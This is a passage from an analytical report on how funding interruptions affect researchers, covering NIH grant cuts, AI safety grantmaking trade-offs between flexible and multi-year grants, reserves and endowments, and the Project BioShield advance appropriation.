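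Several surveys found the same early steps that Tham and colleagues had heard about in interviews. Of the 367 NIH grantees in Massachusetts who answered a *Boston Globe* survey, most had delayed hiring, a third had laid people off, and more than one in six had lost researchers to other countries, according to Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia*. The national figure for losing researchers to other countries was 13 percent in the STAT survey, according to the think tank ITIF. Some universities now admit PhD students only when a department has secured money for them, says the university association AAU.

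Younger researchers are thinking about leaving too. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 biomedical PhD students and postdocs soon after the policy changes began. Barely half said they would probably stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. The survey measured intentions, and many people who say they may leave end up staying.

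People with a cancelled grant also have more reason to answer the surveys, and few of the surveys have a comparison group. The American Society of Naturalists sent its 2026 questionnaire to tens of thousands of scientists and received almost 1,000 answers, a response rate of at most about 5 percent. *A technical report on the impacts of federal policies* (2026), based on those answers, lists lost jobs, lost training and disrupted long-term monitoring, but it isn't a reliable guide to how common they were.

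Spending totals can hide these disruptions. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* (2026) found that NIH funding for members of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine was similar in fiscal 2024 and 2025, but that the mix of grants changed dramatically and competitive awards fell. New investigators were especially vulnerable because most depend on a first R01 grant to start their laboratory.

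Nobody yet knows how many people the terminations will push out of research for good. Oliveira told Fierce Biotech (*NIH grant cuts hit women, early-career scientists the hardest*) that he was only now starting to look at the long-term effects. *Existential dread* (2026), a study of physicists, likewise describes its results as a beginning. The cuts also affected some of the researchers studying them. *The ship is going down and we are powerless*, a survey of researchers in NIH training programmes, came out of a larger project on sexual harassment that NIH had terminated.

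### What nobody has measured in AI safety

There is no known survey of a representative group of AI safety grantees about how late or lost grants affected their work. There is also no count of people who left the field for lack of money, or of projects they abandoned. Tham and colleagues linked NIH grants to tax records, but nobody has similarly linked the grants in Manifund's database to people's later jobs.

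Individual cases show the same kinds of harm. A Cambridge doctoral student dropped out when FTX's money never came, and Lightcone spent much of the following year in debt. But such cases don't show how often an interruption ends a career, and they come disproportionately from groups that survived to report them.

Researchers could have done a better study after FTX's collapse by comparing people whose grants arrived before November 2022 with people who had signed agreements but had not been paid, then checking who was still working on AI safety two years later. Payment dates depended partly on luck, although organisations that asked for their money early may have differed from the rest.

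The field's small size would still have limited such a study. It could probably have detected a very large rise in departures, but would have missed one the size Tham and colleagues found. Suppose 8 percent of people normally leave and an interruption raises that to 11 percent, as in the NIH laboratories. Detecting the difference with the usual 80 percent reliability would take about 1,500 people in each group, and the Future Fund had made only 76 AI grants by June 2022. Detecting a rise from 10 to 30 percent would take about 60 people in each group.

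### What carries over to AI safety

The finding that a second grant matters probably applies best to AI safety. AI safety groups also spend much of their money on salaries, and a group with two donors can use one donor's money while it waits for the other's. This works only if the grant terms allow it and the donors don't both withdraw at once. Grants from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offer less protection than two unrelated grants would, because Coefficient's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, is also paying for almost half of the fund's main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn is still the fund's larger donor.

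Senior researchers at nonprofits may be more vulnerable to funding interruptions than the NIH results suggest. Late renewals didn't push faculty out, probably because professors usually have long contracts and some university salary. But the head of a small AI safety nonprofit is often paid from the same grant as everyone else. If that grant stops, the person who knows the whole research programme may have to leave along with the junior staff.

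AI safety researchers are less likely to see the same fall in earnings. A machine-learning researcher who loses a nonprofit job may find a better-paid one at an AI company within weeks. This makes the interruption easier on the researcher but harder on the nonprofit, which may not be able to hire the person back when the money arrives.

It is also harder to tell whether the field has lost anyone. A researcher who joins a company's safety team may do more useful work there, with access to unreleased models. One who moves to building more capable models has left the field, even if they still have "research" in their job title. A count of grant recipients alone would treat both as losses.

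Babina and colleagues' finding about replacement money has a fairly close parallel in AI safety. If donors cut back and researchers move to AI companies, the work may continue with the employer deciding what gets published, as happens at Google DeepMind. The patent and start-up figures are much less applicable, since AI safety researchers rarely aim to produce patents.

In a field with few laboratories, the effect of one closure depends on whether the others can hire its staff. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues that other laboratories hire the good people who leave. That is probably true of AI safety in 2026, when total funding is growing fast and groups such as FAR.AI have planned to double their staff. It would be much less true if Coefficient withdrew, because most possible employers would be short of money at the same time. The 2025 NIH terminations would be a better guide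 to that situation than the study of late renewals, in which most neighbouring laboratories still had their money.

Funding interruptions do less harm to short projects in some ways. A team that tests language models can save its code, and it has no mouse colony to keep alive or patients to recruit again. But timing matters more, because after a six-month gap the developer may have replaced the model under study, and a warning meant to influence that model's release would arrive too late. AI safety also includes longer work, such as theories of how to align systems that don't exist yet, and the HHMI results are more relevant to that work.

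The field's present growth could leave less money for new grants once funding levels off, as happened after the NIH doubling. Suppose all Coefficient's grants last three years, every group seeks renewal at the same size, and yearly commitments stay at the $1 billion expected for 2026. In 2028, renewing the 2025 grants would take $351 million and leave $649 million for new work. In 2029, renewing the 2026 grants would take the full $1 billion. The real shortage would be milder because grants vary in length and some projects end. Still, a young researcher seeking a first grant in 2029 could find very little money available, even if Coefficient had never cut its giving.

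## Choosing between stable and flexible funding

Multi-year grants can leave a funder with little money for anyone new. The funder has to weigh the security of its current grantees against the chance that better projects will appear later. The right balance depends on how fast the field changes and how much a research team loses when it can't count on next year's money.

### The case for flexibility

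In mid-June 2026, Gates and Szakal reported that NIST was already preparing its budget request for fiscal 2028. That money can't arrive before October 2027, about 15½ months later, and AI models change a lot in that time. One measure of their progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the testing group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

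At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of the tasks that the best models can handle would double about 4.3 times during the 15.5-month wait for the 2028 money. If the trend continues, the best models in October 2027 will handle tasks about 20 times as long as the best models could when NIST was drafting its request.

Some AI safety donors aim to decide within days or weeks. The table compares their waiting times with NIST's. The five-day average comes from BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* page, and the figures for the other donors come from Manifund. The German technology investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026.

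| What the applicant waits for | Time | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grant, average decision | 5 days | 0.05 | 1.03 times |
| GTR fund, target for a first answer | 21 days | 0.2 | 1.1 times |
| Lightcone Commons, planned gap between rounds | 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Coefficient Giving, open calls for proposals | up to 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| NIST, start of fiscal 2028 | 15½ months | 4.3 | 20 times |

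The growth figures depend on METR's trend, which has both supporters and critics. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would put the growth during NIST's wait between 15 and 28 times.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons he estimates from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. But even if the true doubling time were twice METR's estimate, horizons would more than quadruple before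 NIST's 2028 funding arrived.

A stronger reason for caution is that a budget request sets the total funding and the number of posts, but not which models NIST will test. The centre's existing staff can therefore test a model that comes out next week, but the centre can't expand quickly. If a new kind of model needed twice as many testers, NIST would have to move staff from other work or wait for a later budget.

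The donors' speed also has limits. BlueDot's rapid grants go up to $20,000, and its 1,359 awards average about $3,200. Matching one year of the American centre's $10 million would take more than 3,000 awards of that average size. Lightcone Commons plans to hold monthly rounds but does not yet do so. Applications for its first round closed on August 23, 2026, with recommendations expected two months later. By November 1 it had published no results, though at least one recipient already knew its award.

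Flexibility also lets a funder learn from its mistakes. A donor who gives ten groups one-year grants can renew only the best five. If the donor had promised all ten groups three years of funding, it would have to keep paying the ones that did poorly. Congress kept funding the plutonium fuel plant for years after two administrations had tried to stop it, which is an extreme case of the same problem.

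### The case for stability

Some work takes longer than a grant lasts. A PhD usually takes about five years, so a student who starts in 2026 needs support until around 2031. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, is not taking applications for its PhD fellowship in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme. The pause may be a sensible use of flexibility, but even if the fellowship reopens in 2027, that will be a year too late for students applying this year.

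Longer commitments also help groups hire. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists competitive, long-term positions among the benefits of the group's funding, along with research independence and programmes that outlast a single funding cycle. FAR.AI has an interest in praising the grants it received, but the hiring argument is plausible, because a researcher with an offer from an AI company gives up less security by joining a nonprofit with three years of funding than one with eight months.

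Secure funding also makes it easier for a group to publish a finding that its main donor dislikes. A group with 20 months of money left has time to find another donor, while one whose renewal is due next month might soften the finding.

Stability also depends on how much of the money has already arrived. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its grant in October 2026, the recipient lost only the part the fund hadn't yet paid. A two-year commitment paid in monthly instalments might have given little more protection than a short grant, unless the agreement limited the reasons the fund could stop paying.

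The case for stable funding is probably strongest for teams that test models and investigate accidents. These teams have to exist before anyone needs them, because a funder can't recruit specialists, arrange secure access to a company's models and teach a team to work together in the week after an incident. OpenAI could call on Redwood Research after the Hugging Face attack because donors had funded Redwood long before. The US nuclear emergency team is kept ready for the same reason, even though it may go years without finding a real device.

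Such a team can have stable funding without a fixed research plan. It needs to know that it will still exist in two years, but it can wait until next month to decide what to test.

### When is it worth keeping the option to switch?

Suppose a donor has $1 million to spend in each of two years. An existing team would produce 10 units of useful research a year if it were sure of both years' money. With a one-year grant it would produce only 9, because its staff would spend time on fundraising and job applications. At the end of the first year, a better project appears with probability *p*. That project would produce 15 units with the second year's money.

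If the donor commits for two years, the total is:

10 + 10 = 20

If the donor keeps the option to switch, the expected total is:

9 + (1 − *p*) × 9 + *p* × 15 = 18 + 6*p*

The two options are equal when *p*, the chance of a better project, is one-third. The donor should commit if *p* is lower and stay flexible if it is higher.

More generally, let *c* be the research that the team loses each year to insecurity, and *g* the better project's advantage over a secure team. The break-even chance is then:

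*p*\* = 2*c* / (*c* + *g*)

The 2 appears because insecurity harms the team in both years unless the donor switches, while the better project can help only in the second year.

| Yearly loss from insecurity | Output of the better project | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 18% |
| 1 | 15 | 33% |
| 2 | 15 | 57% |
| 1 | 12 | 67% |
| 1 | 20 | 18% |

All these numbers are invented, and the loss from insecurity is especially hard to estimate. A donor who thinks the loss is small will favour one-year grants. But donors are badly placed to judge its size, since grantees have good reason not to admit that insecurity distracts them.

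The example assumes that the new project runs at full speed from its first day, which favors switching. If the project needs six months to hire people, it produces 7.5 units in the second year instead of 15, which is less than the old team would have produced even with insecure funding. Switching would then never increase total output over two years, though it could over five. A donor who expects the next two years to matter most should therefore be slower to replace a working team than one who is planning for a decade.

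The donor could also choose a policy between a firm commitment and a bare one-year grant, such as making one-year grants but promising a parting payment of $200,000 if it switches projects. The team would worry less and lose only a quarter of a unit a year. If a better project appeared, that project would get the remaining $800,000 and produce 12 units. The expected total is 19.5 + 2.25*p*, which is higher than under either simpler policy when the chance of a better project is between 22 and 40 percent. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute did something similar when it gave scientists time to wind down after dropping them.

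A two-year commitment can be worth even more if it funds the team rather than a particular project. If the team is free to take up the new idea, and would produce 13 units from it, the commitment is worth 20 + 3*p*. One-year grants then become the better choice only when the chance of a better project exceeds two-thirds, rather than one-third. This only works if the existing staff can do the new work. A team that studies how models deceive people might switch fairly easily to a new kind of model, but probably not to biosecurity.

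### Multi-year grants

Longer grants need more flexible terms. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving mentioned a grant to Redwood of more than $70 million over two years. On METR's trend, the length of tasks AI can complete would double almost seven times in two years, a roughly hundredfold increase. A detailed list of experiments written at the start would probably be out of date well before the grant ended.

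A donor can also stagger its grants. If it makes three-year grants of equal size and a third of them end each year, it can spend a third of its budget on new work every year. A rolling grant gives a group more protection. Each year the donor decides whether to extend the grant by another year, so a group that loses support still has at least a year or two to wind down or find other money. But the donor has to keep paying during that time, even though it has lost confidence in the group.

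A donor's multi-year total doesn't guarantee funding for any particular grantee. Beckers committed €50 million to the GTR fund over three to seven years, or between about €7 million and €17 million a year. That would support between about 9 and 21 groups that cost €800,000 a year each. The flexible timing is useful to the fund, which can spend faster when it finds good applicants and more slowly when it doesn't, but an applicant can't tell from the total whether the money will last until 2029 or 2033. The fund also supports people rather than set projects, which suits a fast-moving subject.

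Some multi-year announcements commit the donor to very little. Nvidia has announced $250 million of computing time for British research over five years, an average of $50 million a year, but *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports that none of it is under contract. Nvidia still has to choose the providers and agree on the technical design and commercial terms. The computing will come from Nvidia's cloud partners, running on Nvidia chips, and a laboratory can't use it to pay a researcher's salary. Even a signed agreement gives little protection if the donor goes bankrupt, as FTX's grantees discovered.

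Government grants aren't always longer than private ones. AI Forge, a joint programme of the National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA, offers universities about $1.5 million for one year of work on controlling and understanding AI systems. A university that wins an award would have less time than Redwood before it had to look for more money.

### Reserves and endowments

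A reserve lets a group keep paying its staff while it waits for a late grant. The hypothetical five-person group, which costs $75,000 a month, would need $225,000 to cover three months. Among NIH funding gaps longer than a month, the median was 88 days, so a three-month reserve would have outlasted slightly more than half of them. A six-month reserve would require $450,000 and cover many more.

Building a reserve is hard for the groups that most need one. Some grants pay only for listed expenses, so a group can't save any of the money. A donor who sees six months of savings may decide that another applicant needs the grant more. If a donor goes bankrupt, its estate can also claim the savings.

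Donors can instead hold a reserve on behalf of many groups. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about 40 people can approve faster grants between the main rounds, each of whom has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. Lightcone Commons invites some people to make immediate grants and reimburses them from the next round's first allocations to the same project. If the round gives that project less than expected, the person who paid early presumably isn't fully repaid, so these grants may go mainly to groups that look certain to get funding anyway.

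An endowment is a much larger reserve that a group invests and never means to use up. The five-person group would need a $22.5 million endowment to cover its $900,000 annual budget by spending 4 percent a year. The same money could support 25 such groups for a year or five for five years. An endowment therefore makes most sense for work that will be just as useful in 2050, and is a poor choice for a donor who thinks the next few years will largely decide how safely people develop AI.

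Endowments can also fall in value. If the investments lost 30 percent, a 4 percent payout would drop to $630,000, and the group would have to lay people off or spend some of its capital. An endowment of AI company shares could also fall at the same time as other donors' fortunes. The group would answer to no funder, which would protect it if it were right and funders disagreed, but would also make it hard to close if it stopped being useful.

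### Several funders per group

A second funder reduces a group's chance of losing all its funding but increases its chance of losing some of it. Suppose each of two donors provides half of a group's budget and has a 10 percent chance of withdrawing in any year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 percent, compared with 10 percent for a group with one donor, but the chance of losing at least one is 19 percent. A group with two donors will therefore cut back more often but close much less often, which is usually better for a team that could keep working on half its budget.

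Each donor also has its own forms, deadlines and reporting requirements. Lightcone Commons tries to reduce that work by letting applicants reach several donors through one process. Its launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, says donors can join or leave at any time and don't have to commit money in advance. That probably makes it easier to recruit donors, but it means a group can't use the platform's last round to predict its next one.

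Donors on a shared platform may also leave together. Tallinn's tentative $10 million for the first round depended on other donors providing another $10 million. Such a condition encourages others to give, but applicants could have lost Tallinn's money too if the other donors had fallen short. The platform's donors draw on the same evaluators, so a group that the evaluators rate poorly may do badly with several funders at once.

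### Money that doesn't expire, and British settlements

Government agencies rarely have savings, but money that doesn't expire, like the nonproliferation account's, serves a similar purpose. An official can wait for a better contract in November instead of signing a poor one in September. But Congress may subtract whatever is left from the next appropriation, as it has done with that account.

Britain gives departments several years' notice of their budgets. The 2025 Spending Review, which funded the AI Security Institute, set limits on day-to-day spending through the 2028–29 financial year and on investment through 2029–30. The institute can therefore plan three years of hiring with more confidence than its American counterpart. Parliament still approves the money every year, but a government with a majority almost always passes its budget, so a missed deadline is much less likely than in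 the United States.

The main danger is that the government changes its own plan. In 2020, during the pandemic, the UK Treasury abandoned a planned multi-year review and set most budgets for one year. It also cut foreign aid from 0.7 to 0.5 percent of national income, below the target Parliament set in law in 2015. The cut left UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, about £120 million short of its existing commitments to aid-funded projects. Many researchers had to shrink or end work they already had signed grants for.

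### Project BioShield and ten years of money in advance

An advance appropriation is a law that provides money now for use in a later fiscal year. Congress funds most veterans' medical care one year ahead, so the hospitals can keep running through a government shutdown. It went much further in the fiscal 2004 homeland security appropriation, which provided $5.593 billion for ten years of purchases under Project BioShield. This is the closest Congress has come to giving a programme against catastrophic risks the secure long-term funding that many people assume is normal for such programmes.

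Project BioShield paid for treatments and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, drug companies told the government that they saw little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on products that might never have a commercial market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, the programme let the health department promise to buy a product years before it was ready. The limit was eventually ten years. The contract set the quantity and price. The company could receive up to half of the money for reaching agreed stages of development, but it had to deliver the product to get the rest.

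By the end of fiscal 2013, the department had committed $3.309 billion.

| Threat | Main purchases | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | vaccine and two treatments | 1,456 |
| Smallpox | vaccine and an antiviral drug | 1,085 |
| Botulinum toxin | antitoxin | 476 |
| Radiation | treatments for exposure and contamination | 234 |
| Nerve agents | a drug to stop seizures | 58 |

The programme's first contract failed. In November 2004 the department agreed to pay the biotechnology company VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, to be delivered within three years. VaxGen missed a required milestone, and the department cancelled the contract in 2006. Because most of the payment depended on results, the government lost only about $2 million, which VaxGen had spent on security improvements. But the country still didn't have the new vaccine, and the department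 spent $700 million on about 29 million doses of the existing one instead.

Congress also took back or redirected $2.291 billion, or 41 percent of the original fund. It cancelled only $25 million of that, and moved $137 million to pandemic influenza and $304 million to basic research on infectious diseases. The remaining $1.825 billion paid for developing products that weren't yet ready for a BioShield contract, mostly through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress created in 2006.

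About 80 percent of the diverted money therefore stayed within the same effort, but went to helping companies finish products instead of buying finished ones. That was arguably a good use of money when few products were ready. Still, a company that had counted on the full $5.6 billion as a guaranteed market could reasonably feel misled.

Nearly all the diversions came between fiscal 2009 and 2013. By then the department was spending much more slowly than planned, at an average of $330 million a year over the decade instead of about $560 million. Members of Congress who needed money for a related purpose could draw on the large unspent balance. The Congressional Research Service points out that a longer advance also gives later Congresses more chances to take some of the money.

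The ten-year limit may also have created a rush to spend. In September 2013, the last month before the money expired, the department committed at least $315 million, nearly a tenth of everything it spent under the programme. Some of the products it funded that month may simply have become ready then, but people usually blame this kind of late spending on one-year budgets.

Congress returned to yearly funding in fiscal 2014. It had authorized $2.8 billion over the next five years, or $560 million a year on average, but appropriated only $255 million for the first year's purchases. It also gave BARDA $415 million directly, so BARDA no longer had to draw on money meant for purchases. Together, those appropriations came to $670 million, more than the old fund had provided per year for all its uses. The return to yearly budgets therefore reduced the guaranteed market for finished products without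 reducing overall funding.

Drug companies argued that they needed the longer guarantee to persuade their managers and outside investors to back this work. They had a commercial interest in saying so, but a company deciding in 2014 whether to start an eight-year project did have much less guaranteed funding to rely on. The Congressional Research Service replied that NASA and the Defense Department manage complicated purchases with annual funding. However, NASA's NEO Surveyor received about half the planned amount in 2023, which weakens this argument.

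Congress kept one useful feature of the old fund by letting the $255 million last until the department spent it. This helps because several products may be ready to buy in one year and none in the next. But the health secretary also gained the power to move up to $1.4 billion of BioShield money to BARDA between 2014 and 2018, which in principle could have included the entire $255 million. Congress later authorized money for the years after 2018, but ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, lists it as not yet appropriated.

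The value of a programme that prepares for rare disasters is also hard to prove. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service suggested that legislators might stop funding BioShield because the kind of attack it prepares for had not occurred since 2001 and it was hard to tell how much safer the programme had made the country. An AI testing centre with ten years of funding could face the same argument after a few years without a serious accident, and Congress could take back any money it hadn't spent.

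BioShield's method would also fit only part of AI safety. A government can specify a number of vaccine doses in a contract, but an understanding of how models deceive people is much harder to specify. The method suits narrower goals, such as a security inspection. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, in which they would help check each other's security before releasing models. Like a BioShield contract, the prize is offered before the work exists and pays for results. It has no deadline, so companies have time to negotiate, but a small nonprofit organising the inspections would still need money for salaries in the meantime. The fund says it will consider separate grants for that.
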